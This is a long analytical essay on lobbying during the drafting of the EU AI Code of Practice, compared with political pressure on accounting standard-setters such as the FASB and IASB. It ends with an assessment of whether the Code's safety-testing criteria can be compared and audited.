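Companies sometimes had the better argument. In the first draft, the chairs wanted Model Reports to match the documents a company used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that lawyers would then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it. The chairs dropped the requirement in the second draft and explained why in a short note. If lawyers would have discouraged the research, the change improved the Code. Consultation is meant to allow this kind of influence, but the chairs gave no similar explanation for the changes on discrimination or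 the indicators, so readers cannot tell whether good arguments prompted those too.

### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration opposed European technology rules throughout the later drafting. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that tightening the rules on American technology companies would be a "terrible mistake". That month President Trump also threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined those companies.

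The US Mission to the EU then wrote to the Commission about the Code itself. Bloomberg reported in April that the mission had called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving the letter.

The letter cannot explain the third draft, which came out about six weeks before the letter was reported. It could have affected the final text, but the changes after April were mixed. The chairs dropped the copyright checks on third-party data, but they kept external evaluation and partly restored the coverage of discrimination. The general political climate is a better explanation than the letter for the changes in March. Benifei thought that American pressure was real and that it was naive to expect concessions to satisfy the administration.

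The Commission denied that anyone had received special treatment. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Kroet that participants had "the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels". This is wrong, because only providers had their own series of workshops, though this access does not prove that they influenced the text.

### The threat not to sign

The companies had power mainly because signing was voluntary. Suppose it would cost a developer €10 million a year to keep the Code's commitments and €8 million to show in some other way that it complied with the Act. The developer would be better off refusing to sign. The chairs could change that by removing commitments until the Code cost less than €8 million to follow, and the Commission could do so by supervising non-signatories more strictly, which would make the alternative more expensive. But only the developer knows what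 the commitments would cost it, and it has an incentive to exaggerate.

Refusals to sign would also have caused problems for the Commission. The AI Office would have had to judge each company's methods separately, and a code that no large developer had signed would have been an obvious failure. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory. The representative thought the drafters wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign", but not everything.

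Nemitz and Oueslati made the same complaint in June 2025. They argued that officials had turned the signatures of large technology companies into a measure of success, which gave those companies a reason to withhold them. They thought the Commission had more power than it was using. It could still have given the Code general validity without the companies' consent, even in a stricter version. They also argued that American courts might treat a refusal to follow the Code as negligence. That seems optimistic, since no American court was obliged to take the Code into account.

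Meta was the most open in threatening not to sign. In a confidential paper on the second draft, it called the text "regulatory overreach". Accounts of its public position differ. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. They took this as proof that the decision had little to do with the Code's contents. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes.

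Meta's leverage depended on whether its refusal was final or conditional. If it was final, the chairs had nothing to gain by weakening the text for Meta, whereas a conditional refusal gave them a reason to make concessions. Google may well have been in a stronger bargaining position than Meta, because it had cast doubt on its participation without ruling it out, and concessions could still win it over.

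Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models and took part in the provider workshops, welcomed much of the systemic-risk section in the third draft. It supported the requirements for openness about release decisions and for scientific evidence, but criticised other parts.

### Who signed

The list that the Commission published at the start of August 2025 named 26 full signatories, although another version on its website has 21. They include most of the best-known Western developers, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several signed with reservations. When Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced at the end of July that the company would sign, he warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. He was still unhappy about copyright and the possible exposure of trade secrets.

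Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. Microsoft signed the Code despite having made much the same objection to the second draft.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter and described the copyright provisions as overreach. Copyright was the chapter in which the chairs had given way most clearly, so those concessions failed to win xAI, just as the Code as a whole failed to win Meta. They may have mattered more to Google and Microsoft, which had asked for them and did sign. Nobody can show that either company would have stayed out if the checks on third-party data had remained.

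## Lobbying of accounting standard-setters and what due process does about it

AI developers put pressure on the Code's drafters by threatening not to sign. Listed companies cannot refuse an accounting standard, and the accounting boards consult for longer and more publicly than the Code's chairs did. Even so, companies and governments have forced the boards to back down. *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) describes 35 cases of political lobbying since the 1940s. Zeff uses the term for pressure on a board not to issue a proposed standard, usually with an open or implied threat. A company that writes to argue that a rule would misstate profits is taking part in ordinary consultation, but if it also asks a senator to abolish the board, it is lobbying politically.

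### Stock options, 1984 to 2004

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and it grants a manager 1,000 options to buy at $50 at any time in the next ten years. Under the American rule of 1972, the cost of each option was the share price on the day of the grant minus the option price. That came to zero, so the company recorded no expense.

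But the right to pay later is worth something. At 5% interest, $50 payable in ten years is worth about $30.70 today ($50 ÷ 1.05¹⁰). If the shares pay no dividends, each option is therefore worth at least $19.30, and the manager has received at least $19,300. A rival that paid its manager the same amount in cash would report a lower profit.

The FASB took up accounting for employee stock options in March 1984. By 1987 it favoured the minimum value method, but it reconsidered in 1988 because respondents strongly opposed it, according to *The FASB's conceptual framework and political support* (Mozes, 1998). In June 1993 the board published an exposure draft that would have made companies record the full estimated value of options as an expense. It allowed six months for comment, planned public hearings and tested the proposal with the audit firm KPMG (FASB, 1993).

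Technology companies and start-ups led the opposition to the FASB's proposal to treat stock options as an expense. They argued that nobody could value the options reliably, and that recording an expense would force them to cut the option plans their growth depended on. The board received over 500 letters before it published the proposal and another 1,786 in response to the exposure draft, the vast majority of them hostile. The six largest accounting firms sent a joint letter of concern. A committee of the accounting profession that had urged the FASB in 1982 to treat options as an expense wrote in late 1993 to oppose doing so.

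FASB (1995) had good answers to most of the objections. Medical insurance is not a direct substitute for salary either, but companies deduct its cost. If options motivated staff enough to pay for themselves, a company would have no reason to drop them after the rule changed. The critics had a stronger point about measurement. Employees cannot sell their options, and Mozes cites evidence that executives exercise ten-year options after five or six years on average, so valuing them over the full ten years overstates their value. The board therefore based the calculation on how long employees were expected to hold the options.

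The board's answers did not settle the matter because its opponents had gone to Congress. In July 1993, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to stop the SEC from requiring the expense, whatever the FASB decided. In November, with the comment period still open, Senator Lieberman's office (1993) used the board's own procedure against it, accusing the board of treating its position as beyond debate and asking the SEC to take over. Another bill would have required SEC approval for every new accounting standard.

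In March 1994, Silicon Valley employees rallied against the FASB's proposal to make companies count employee stock options as an expense. The memo announcing the rally blamed "7 FASB Bureaucrats", according to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*. The Senate voted almost unanimously for a resolution urging the board not to proceed. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had supported the proposal but now advised the board not to risk its future, and in December 1994 the board dropped the requirement. The standard it issued in October 1995 let companies leave the expense out when calculating profit if they disclosed its effect in a note.

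FASB wrote that the dispute had "threatened the future of accounting standards setting in the private sector", and that it had chosen disclosure to end the dispute, not because it thought disclosure was the best solution. It also refused to endorse objections it did not believe, because doing so could obstruct later reforms. Two of the seven board members dissented and called the threat to the board an inappropriate reason for the decision.

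The FASB's explanation of its retreat on stock options does not name Congress or the SEC. Anyone reading the standard in 1995 could see that pressure had decided the outcome, but not who had applied it. The SEC's public letter of April 1995, which Mozes quotes, congratulated the board on "a careful deliberative process". Years later, the board blamed opposition from business and Congress that "directly threatened the existence of the FASB", as Accounting Today's *Dickering Around with Stock Options* reported.

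In March 2004 the FASB again proposed that companies record stock options as an expense. It gave respondents three months to comment, half as long as in 1993. Accounting Today's *Cisco Employees Flood FASB* (2004) reported close to 2,000 letters from employees of Cisco, which denied organising them. By September the board's website listed over 6,500 letters, Prucyk wrote in the Journal of Accountancy. The board issued the standard in December 2004, despite a bill in the House of Representatives that would in effect have blocked it.

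The board consulted for longer in the case it lost, though it received more letters in the one it won. Its political support had changed by then. The SEC Historical Society credits the accounting scandals that led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the companies that had begun recording the expense voluntarily, and the SEC's "unwavering support". The international board was working on a similar rule, and the FASB no longer depended on voluntary contributions from companies.

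### Fair value in the financial crisis

Fair value is, roughly, the price an asset would fetch today. Banks that held bonds for trading had to report them at fair value and record any fall in price as a loss. When markets stopped working normally in 2008, banks argued that panic prices made them look weaker than they were. But investors trying to tell which banks were in trouble had good reason to want to see those prices.

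European banks also complained that American rules allowed a bank to move assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances, while the international rules did not. On 7 October 2008 the EU's finance ministers called for an end to differences in treatment between American and European banks. The IASB issued an amendment on 13 October without an exposure draft. The trustees had allowed it to suspend due process, according to *Reclassification of financial assets* (2008), a KPMG update in The Philippine Star.

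The amendment applied from 1 July, more than three months before the board issued it, so banks could choose with hindsight whether to use it. For example, a bank whose bonds fell in value from €95 million on 1 July to €70 million at the end of September could decide in October to treat them as loans from July onwards. It could then avoid reporting the €25 million fall, unless it expected the borrowers to default. In November the board had to issue a further amendment on the effective date and transition.

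The IASB's chairman, Sir David Tweedie, told British members of parliament that month that the European Commission had legislation ready for a carve-out, according to Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* (2008). The carve-out would have dropped the restrictions on moving assets between categories in the EU, so that banks could put them "anywhere". The members of parliament accused the board of caving in. Tweedie said he had considered resigning but feared that a carve-out would wreck the effort to agree on worldwide standards.

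He may have been right that the alternative was worse, but his choice shows that an accounting board can face the same problem as the Code's chairs. The IASB needs governments to adopt its standards, so a government can pressure it by threatening to withdraw, much as Google or Meta could pressure the chairs by refusing to sign. In 2008 the threat came from the Commission, which later organised the Code's drafting.

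Mazars' *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39* found that in a small sample of twelve European banks, eleven had used the amendment to reclassify assets and avoided €13.5 billion of losses. Across a wider group of 219 European banks, about a third made extensive use of the amendment.

The American board did consult, but only briefly. At a hearing on 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee warned that Congress would act if the FASB and the SEC did not quickly improve the guidance on fair value. Robert Herz, the FASB's chairman, had expected to publish proposals in early April and finish by the end of June, according to the blog post *FASB SEC commit to provide fair value* (2009). By the end of the hearing he had agreed to finish within three weeks.

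The board published its proposals on 17 March and accepted comments until 1 April. On 2 April it discussed more than 600 letters and approved the guidance at a single meeting. Sarno, Reese and colleagues, in *Board Approves Three FASB Staff Positions*, describe the letters as divided and the discussion as extensive, but the board could not have weighed 600 letters properly overnight. The new guidance gave banks more help deciding when a market was too inactive, or a sale too distressed, for its price to be relied on, and changed how they reported losses on securities that had fallen in value.

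FASB said it had gathered views intensively, including in many face-to-face meetings. The head of the Center for Audit Quality, an auditors' organisation, praised the board for seeking out a range of opinions, and the American Bankers Association welcomed the result. The Accountant reported that the IASB this time resisted pressure to copy the American change.

The FASB set its 15-day comment period as an emergency measure under threat from Congress, whereas the 14 days that the Code's chairs allowed for comments on their first draft were planned.

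### Who lobbies, and do letters matter?

The classic study of corporate lobbying of accounting standard-setters is Watts and Zimmerman's *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978). It assumes that managers support whichever rule serves their interests, which is not always the one that produces the highest reported profit. Large profits can attract taxes and regulation, so a very large company may prefer a rule that makes it look less profitable. Other companies should oppose that rule if the extra bookkeeping is expensive enough to justify lobbying. Watts and Zimmerman tested the theory on companies' submissions to the FASB about adjusting accounts for inflation, and the results fitted it.

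The theory fits the stock-option fight less well. Start-ups behaved as predicted, but so many large companies joined them that avoiding regulators' attention cannot have been everyone's main concern. The test on the inflation letters also covered only companies that chose to write, so it provides little evidence about those that stayed silent.

*Lobbying of Accounting Standard-Setting Bodies in the U.K. and the U.S.A.* (Sutton, 1984) explains why some affected parties don't lobby. Sutton argued that lobbying is worthwhile only if the likely gain exceeds the cost. An investor with shares in 100 companies gains a little from better accounts at each one, while a single company may have a great deal to lose from the rule that would improve them. Sutton therefore expected companies to lobby more than users of accounts, and large companies more than small ones. He also expected lobbying to work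 best early, before a board had committed to a proposal.

Dennis Dammerman, then finance chief of General Electric and a trustee of the FASB's parent foundation, gave companies the same advice. Before the stock-option draft appeared, he told a meeting of 45 people, mostly finance chiefs, that he opposed the change and that companies should make their views known at once. *Employee stock option follies* quotes him as saying that they could not "wait for the exposure draft". As a trustee he was supposed to protect the board's procedure, but he was telling companies that the formal comment period would come too late.

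The letters that do arrive are not always independent of one another. Abekah (2002) examined the ten Canadian accounting drafts that drew the most responses and found significant agreement between the largest audit firms and their clients. The auditors may have followed their clients, the clients may have followed their auditors, or they may have agreed independently. In each case, a board that counted letters would risk counting some opinions twice.

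Researchers also have trouble linking comment letters to outcomes. If a board changes a rule after 200 companies object, it may have accepted their argument or responded to private pressure from a minister. Kirsch and Day (2001), in *Lobbying and the International Accounting Standards Committee*, found that outsiders used both formal and informal channels to influence the IASB's predecessor between 1993 and 1998. The committee also lobbied outsiders to win support for its standards. The AI Office was in a similar position when it asked for comments on the Code while trying to persuade the same companies to sign it.

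### Thin political markets

Most accounting standards, unlike those on stock options and bank losses, never get into the newspapers. Karthik Ramanna, then at Harvard, argued in his book *Political Standards* (2015) that companies have more influence over these obscure standards. He calls the making of such rules a thin political market. *Political Standards Accounting for Legitimacy* (2015), a summary of his argument, gives three conditions for such a market: managers have the expertise that regulators need, they have a strong financial interest in the outcome, and they face little political opposition.

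One of Ramanna's cases is goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets. In 1999 the FASB proposed that buyers should write goodwill off over no more than 20 years. After companies objected, it decided in 2001 to require only that buyers test goodwill for a loss in value, using estimates that depend heavily on managers' judgement. The managers who would make these estimates could follow the argument, but hardly any voters could.

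*Corporate Accounting System Has Been Captured by Special Interests New Book Charges*, in Corporate Crime Reporter, quotes Ramanna as writing that the "evidence suggests special-interest capture of the accounting rule-making process". "Capture" may be too strong, since companies do sometimes lose, as they did over stock options in 2004, and a board that follows expert advice will often agree with companies because the companies are right. But Ramanna's account explains why open meetings may achieve little. They constrain a board only if someone whose interests differ from the companies' attends and understands the discussion.

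Ramanna's three conditions fit the Code's rules on evaluating models better than its rules on copyright. Writers and publishers knew copyright well and opposed the developers on it from the start. Far fewer people could judge how many engineering hours an external evaluation would take, or when one model is similar enough to another not to need a new evaluation, and most of those who could worked for the developers.

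Public attention does not necessarily help the side with the better argument. Technology companies won the 1994 dispute over accounting for stock options partly by making it public, and the board's technical answers counted for little once Congress was involved. A board may therefore face pressure over both obscure and well-known rules, though the pressure over obscure ones is less visible.

### What due process does about pressure

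The best defence of due process is that it makes influence visible and harder to exert. A company that wants a change must give its reasons in a signed letter, where competitors and critics can attack them. The board must discuss the change in public and explain it in writing. If the board makes the change without a good argument, it must either admit this or invent a reason that others can test.

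The stock-option standard is good evidence for this view. The board gave up the rule but published its explanation of why options were an expense, and its successors could start from that explanation nine years later. The international amendment of October 2008 went through no such process, so users of accounts had no chance to object before banks began applying it. The current Handbook prevents a repeat, at least on paper, because the trustees may shorten a comment period but not abolish it.

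Due process also helps lobbyists. The six months allowed in 1993 gave technology companies time to organise, and the FASB wrote that the controversy had escalated throughout the consultation. But a shorter period would have hurt critics with small staffs more than companies with large ones.

A more serious objection is that the decisive influence may never be recorded. Levitt did not give his 1994 advice to the board in a comment letter. The public file also leaves out what a company says at a private meeting with two board members, and why the trustees preferred one candidate for the board to another.

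The choice of board members can affect the standards. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, found that FASB members with a background in financial services were more likely to propose fair-value methods. They may have done so because they sincerely thought market prices were the best information, not because anyone lobbied them. But a company that helped such a person get onto the board could gain more than it would from years of sending comment letters.

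Influence can also come from inside a board. *Internal lobbying at the IASB*, a study based on interviews and the board's documents, attributes the failure of a liabilities project partly to group loyalties and the way the board managed its projects. Outsiders watching the public meetings would have found these causes harder to see than the failure itself.

Due process is incomplete, as the objection shows, but it can still be useful. A company gains less from a private conversation with the board if the board must later defend the resulting change in public and someone is there to challenge that defence.

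### The Code under accounting rules

If the Code's drafters had worked under the IASB's current rules, the public would have seen some, but far from all, of the influence on them.

| Influence in 2024–2025 | On the record? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments on the drafts | Yes | The board publishes the letters, apart from sensitive passages |
| Contractors' summaries of the comments | Mostly | The staff normally publish their papers |
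| The chairs' debates between drafts | Mostly | The board decides in public, though a few members may talk privately |
| Dropping the performance indicators | Yes | The board must give reasons, and members who vote against the standard must explain why |
| Provider workshops | Partly | Companies may meet staff and small groups of members in private |
| The revised text developers saw in June 2025 | Partly | The board may show drafts to selected reviewers and need not publish their comments |
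| Papers sent to national ministries | No | They never reach the board |
| The American letter to the Commission | No | It went to the public authority, not to the drafters |
| Threats not to sign | Only if made in letters or meetings on the record | The board may omit them from its reasons |
| Lobbying over who would be a chair | No | The trustees do not deliberate in public about candidates |

Publishing the written comments would have helped most. In papers to member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording about discrimination. If they also sent that wording to the chairs, publication could have let other participants notice the match in January 2025 and answer the argument before the third draft appeared. The companies might still have won, but the chairs would have had the reply when they decided.

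Due process rules in accounting would have done less about the workshops. They do not prohibit private meetings with companies, so a group of chairs small enough to meet privately could still have heard the developers' objections first. But the chairs would then have had to present any resulting change in public. The rules would also have mattered for the draft that developers received in June, because other participants would already have watched the chairs decide what to change.

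Accounting due process would not have brought the papers sent to ministries into the drafting record. Microsoft's papers are public only through the German lobbying register. A standard-setter can publish the papers it receives but cannot make a government do the same, so a public register of lobbying papers would have added something that neither accounting board provides.

Influence is hardest to record when drafters respond to a threat that nobody has repeated. The chairs knew that the largest developers might refuse to sign, and may have softened a measure for that reason without being asked. A published basis for conclusions would have required them to give a reason for the change, though not necessarily the true one. If they had been as frank as the FASB was in 1995, whoever revises the Code would know which measures the chairs had rejected on their merits and which they had given up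 to win signatures, and could propose the latter again.

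## Whether the Code's safety criteria can be compared and audited

Due process is meant to produce rules that different companies apply in much the same way and that auditors can check. How the chairs drafted the Code does not settle whether they produced such rules, because good tests can be written in a hurry and a board that consults widely can still issue a standard that auditors cannot use. The European Commission describes the safety and security chapter as containing "concrete state-of-the-art practices". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Both descriptions may be right even if the chapter is not concrete enough to audit.

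### Tests from auditing and accounting

Auditors check many things besides accounts, such as sustainability reports and statements that a company has obeyed a law. For this work they follow the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). (The IAASB writes auditing standards and is separate from the IASB, which writes accounting standards.) *ISAE 3000* defines criteria as the "benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the underlying subject matter". For the gym, the subject matter is its business in December and the benchmark is the revenue standard. For an AI model, the subject matter is the danger it poses, and the benchmarks are the tests and limits that a provider uses to judge whether the danger is acceptable.

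Criteria are suitable if they have five characteristics:

- Relevance: the resulting information helps its intended readers make decisions.
- Completeness: the information leaves out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different auditors who use the criteria in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the information is free from bias.
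- Understandability: the intended readers can understand it.

ICAEW, an accountancy institute, gives the list in almost the same words, but its entry for reliability refers to "similarly qualified practitioners". That addition is sensible here because few people can run the tests.

Reliability is the hardest of the five characteristics for a safety claim to meet, because the IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as suitable criteria. An auditor who cannot find suitable criteria must decline the engagement unless a law requires it, and even then she may not claim to have followed the standard. If she discovers the problem after starting, she must consider withdrawing, and if she continues, she must give a qualified or adverse opinion or decline to give one. She cannot solve the problem by offering limited rather than reasonable assurance, the two levels the IAASB recognises,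 because criteria that are unsuitable for one are unsuitable for the other.

The auditor may, however, report on a single aspect of the subject if suitable criteria exist for that aspect, though she may need to make clear that her report does not cover the rest. Readers must also be able to see the criteria to understand her opinion.

The IAASB lets an auditor presume that criteria are suitable if they meet readers' needs and come from either a law or a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent due process. Criteria from a group without such a process can still be suitable, but the auditor may have to do more work to establish that. The Code is somewhere in between, since recognised experts wrote it and published three drafts but settled the final text in private. A cautious auditor would probably examine its criteria rather than presume they are suitable. The presumption would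 not help much anyway, because it could cover only the benchmarks in the Code, and the chairs left the most important one, the level of acceptable risk, for each provider to set.

The second test comes from the IASB's Conceptual Framework, which sets out the ideas behind its standards. The Hong Kong edition, HKICPA's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2022), lists comparability and verifiability among four qualities that enhance information if it is already relevant and faithful to the facts. *International Accounting Standards Board's Conceptual Framework*, from the finance exam-study website AnalystPrep, defines comparability as the quality that lets readers identify and understand similarities and differences between items. *Qualitative characteristics*, from another exam-study website, aCOWtancy, defines information as verifiable if knowledgeable and independent observers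 can reach a consensus on whether it represents an event faithfully.

Comparability is also different from consistency. A gym that books all its fee income in December every year is consistent, but that does not make its accounts comparable with another gym's. The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* lists comparability between countries as one aim of the Foundation's standards, so that investors can make informed decisions.

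Information can pass an audit and still not be comparable. In an example from the IAASB, one company measures customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it has resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. An auditor could verify both figures, but readers could not use them to tell which company's customers are more satisfied.

### How a signatory builds a safety claim

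The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs gave OpenAI's o3 as an example from 2025. A provider about to release a model of this class that is good at programming would have to decide whether the model would help criminals attack computer systems.

The final text by Samwald and colleagues requires every signatory to assess four risks, including cyber offence. To find other risks, signatories consider five types of harm: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They write scenarios for each risk. For example, a small criminal group might use the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write an attack that exploits it. The number of scenarios and their level of detail must be "appropriate".

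The provider can test the model with sets of questions, practical tasks, attempts to make it misbehave, or studies of how much better people perform with its help. The tests must be at least state of the art. They must measure accurately, predict behaviour outside the test reasonably well, and give the same result when repeated. The testers must also try hard to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. They must be at least as skilled as the attackers in the scenario and give the model at least the tools it will have in normal use. If the scenario includes a persistent attacker, the provider should therefore ask each question more than once. In the earlier example, a dangerous model could score 2% instead of 18% if it was asked each question only once.

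The provider estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, in numbers or in words. One signatory could report a 1–2% chance of €500 million to €1 billion in damage and another a "moderate" risk, and both would be following the Code.

Under Commitment 4, the provider judges whether a model's risks are acceptable, and the rest of the claim depends on this judgement. For each of the four listed risks, the provider must define measurable tiers of danger based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It explains in its Safety and Security Framework how it uses the tiers and why this keeps the risk acceptable. It also adds a safety margin in case, for instance, the tests have understated the model's abilities. The chapter does not set a level for any tier.

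If the provider finds the risk acceptable, it may go ahead. If not, it must add safeguards, hold back or restrict the model as necessary, and then repeat the assessment.

The Framework must also contain an estimate of when the provider will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. This is one of the more useful requirements for an auditor, because anyone with access to last year's forecast can check how accurate it was. A provider that is repeatedly surprised by its own models probably needs a wider safety margin.

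The provider gives the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. It can submit the report up to 15 business days late if it has supplied an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The report contains all test results relevant to understanding the risks, the scoring methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

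The provider must also give its reasons for calling the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would fail. It might write that its case depends on nobody being able to remove the safeguards in under a week. If someone then did it in a day, the AI Office would know that the case had failed, and the provider would have to update its report. Providers must in any case update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

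**External evaluation.** Independent evaluators also test the model, unless one of the two exemptions applies. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, but the text does not specify how much income from one provider makes an evaluator dependent.

These evaluators are closer to a testing laboratory than to an auditor. They measure what the model can do, while the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable and tells the AI Office whether the evaluators' findings affected that decision. Nobody outside the provider has to give an opinion on the safety claim as a whole. Under a separate commitment, the provider's board receives assurance that the provider's procedures are adequate, but the provider needs outside help with this only "as appropriate".

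A provider can be exempt from external evaluation, publishing a summary and six-monthly updates if its new model is similar in safety to an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. The provider must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight tests, beyond a negligible margin of error, and there must be no known difference or new scenario that materially raises the risk. But the provider may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk.

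Small capability increases can add up over several releases. Suppose a reference model solves 40% of a set of cyber tasks and its successor solves 42%, which the provider considers a minor increase. Once the successor has been through its own assessment, it can serve as the reference for a model that scores 44%. After five such releases the score is 50%, and no release has lost the exemption. The appendix does not require the fifth model to be compared with the first. However, the AI Office would see the whole series and could object, and a careful provider would notice the trend itself.

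When publication is necessary, the provider must publish a summary of the Model Report that describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. A reader may learn that the cyber risk was acceptable without learning the model's score or the limit for acceptable risk.

### What an auditor could check

Parts of the chapter are precise enough for a routine audit, and other parts depend on the provider's judgement.

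| Part of the chapter | What an auditor could check | What needs the provider's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The AI Office had access within five business days; the provider reviewed the document within 12 months | Whether it is "state-of-the-art" |
| Risk identification | The provider assessed the four listed risks | Whether any other risk is systemic; how many scenarios are enough |
| Tests | They took place; the report contains the results and samples | Whether testers tried hard enough; whether the results predict real attacks |
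| Acceptance | The tiers refer to capabilities; the model has not reached at least one | Where each tier begins; how wide the safety margin is; what is "acceptable" |
| External evaluation | An outside evaluator took part, or the provider can show that it searched for one | Whether the evaluator was "adequately qualified" and had "adequate" access |
| Protection against theft | A register of the devices that store the model; access checks at least every six months | Whether a substitute measure works as well as the listed one |
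| Serious incidents | The first report arrived within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether there was enough reason to suspect the model |
| Public summary | A summary is online | Whether publication was "necessary" |

The middle column would be worth auditing by itself. An auditor could catch a provider that had invented its test results, left out one of the four risks or reported an incident late. The IAASB's rules would allow a report on those points alone. The chairs could evidently write precise criteria when they wanted to. The clearest ones concern protecting models against theft. The chapter's glossary describes one kind of attacker that signatories must guard against as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. An auditor could test a provider's protections by hiring a team of about that size to try to steal the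 model.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published a template Framework (METR, 2025) whose headings follow the Code's safety chapter, with sections for providers to fill in. If two providers used it, a reader could find the limit for cyber risk in the same place in both documents, but the limits could still differ.

The words in the right-hand column are harder to define precisely, and the glossary only partly helps. It defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, through best practice, the state of the art or something better. "Best practice" means whatever providers of these models accept as best, so a weak test would qualify if they all accepted it. "State of the art" is a stronger requirement because it has to go beyond best practice, but people will disagree about where the forefront of a young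 field is.

An auditor could assess some of what is in that column. Auditors of accounts routinely assess managers' judgements, such as how many customers will fail to pay, using past payments as evidence. An expert could likewise show that a provider's testers did too little by applying a published technique they had not tried and getting a much higher score. An auditor with expert help could therefore assess the quality of the tests to some extent, but would have far less evidence for deciding whether a tier should begin at 30% or 50%.

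### Two models that score 40%

Suppose providers A and B test their models on the same 500 cyber-offence tasks, with the same tools and the same number of attempts. Each model solves 200 tasks, or 40%. A's Framework starts its dangerous tier at 50%, and B's starts its at 30%.

A's model is below the limit, so A calls the risk acceptable and releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. B's model is above the limit. B has to apply the safeguards that its Framework lists for the tier, say a filter that blocks requests for attack code and identity checks for some users. It then assesses the model again, calls the risk acceptable and releases it too. (B also needs a higher tier that the model has not reached, perhaps at 60%.)

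With full access to both companies, an auditor could certify that:

- the tests took place before release, on the tasks listed;
- each model solved 200 of the 500 tasks, which she could confirm by running some of them again;
- each company compared the score with the limit in its own Framework;
- B put its extra safeguards in place;
- both Model Reports reached the AI Office on time.

An auditor could not certify that the cyber risk from provider A's model is acceptable, only that it is acceptable by A's criteria. The same would be true of provider B's model and B's criteria.

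If both companies publish summaries, A will report that its model stayed below A's cyber limit, and B will report that its model crossed B's limit and received extra safeguards. A reader would probably conclude that A's model is safer, when B's is safer because the two models are equally capable and B's has more protection.

B's limit is not necessarily better. A may have evidence that the tasks are much easier than real attacks, so a model that solves 40% of them would be of little use to criminals. B may be more cautious, or may have had the extra safeguards ready and lost nothing by setting a low limit. The reasons should be in each company's Framework, but the public may see only a summary.

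A limit of 50% partly meets the five characteristics. It is easy to understand, and it is reliable in the narrow sense that any two auditors would agree that 40% is below it. It may be incomplete, because it takes no account of safeguards or of how many people will use the model. Its main weakness is neutrality, because A sets the limit and benefits from a high one. The IAASB tells auditors to consider who selected the criteria and how much scope there was for bias, and an audit is more likely to serve a rational purpose if the intended readers helped select them. Under the Code, the public has no part in setting A's limit.

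The order in which a signatory sets its limits and runs its tests could also matter. A new signatory must confirm its Framework at least two weeks before release, but the chapter does not require it to set the limits before testing. It could therefore see a score of 40% and then set the limit at 50%. An auditor could compare the dates and point out the sequence, but could not call it a breach. The chapter offers some protection for later changes, because each update to the Framework must include a note of what changed and why.

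A also chooses its safety margin. If it subtracts 5 points for possible errors, its working limit is 45% and the model passes. If it subtracts 12 points, the limit is 38% and the same model fails. The chapter requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk and to take account of uncertainties. A could defend either figure, and an auditor could confirm only that A had a margin and applied it.

Chance also affects the score. If the tasks are a random sample of everything an attacker might want to do, the usual 95% range around a score of 40% extends 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ n) on either side, where n is the number of tasks. With 500 tasks the range is about 36% to 44%, which lies entirely between the two limits. With 50 tasks it is about 26% to 54%, which includes both limits, so the test could not show which side of either one the model was on. The chairs mention large enough samples as one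 way to show that a test is accurate, but they don't say how large.

All this assumes that A and B used the same tasks, which the chapter does not require. If each wrote its own, A's 40% might come from hard tasks and B's from easy ones. The scores could still be verifiable, since an independent expert could repeat each test and reach the same figure, but they would not be comparable.

### A lease of 100 a year

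A company rents a shop for three years and pays 100 at the end of each year. Suppose the accounting rule requires it to report what it owes at today's value, using an interest rate of 5%. The first payment is worth 95.2 today (100 ÷ 1.05), the second 90.7 (100 ÷ 1.05²) and the third 86.4 (100 ÷ 1.05³). The liability is the sum of these, 272.3.

An auditor can read the contract, check the rate and redo the sum. A second company with the same lease and the same rate will also report 272.3, and one that reports 544.6 has twice the commitment. Without the rule, one company might add up the payments and report 300 while another reported nothing until the rent fell due, and a reader would have much the same trouble as with A and B.

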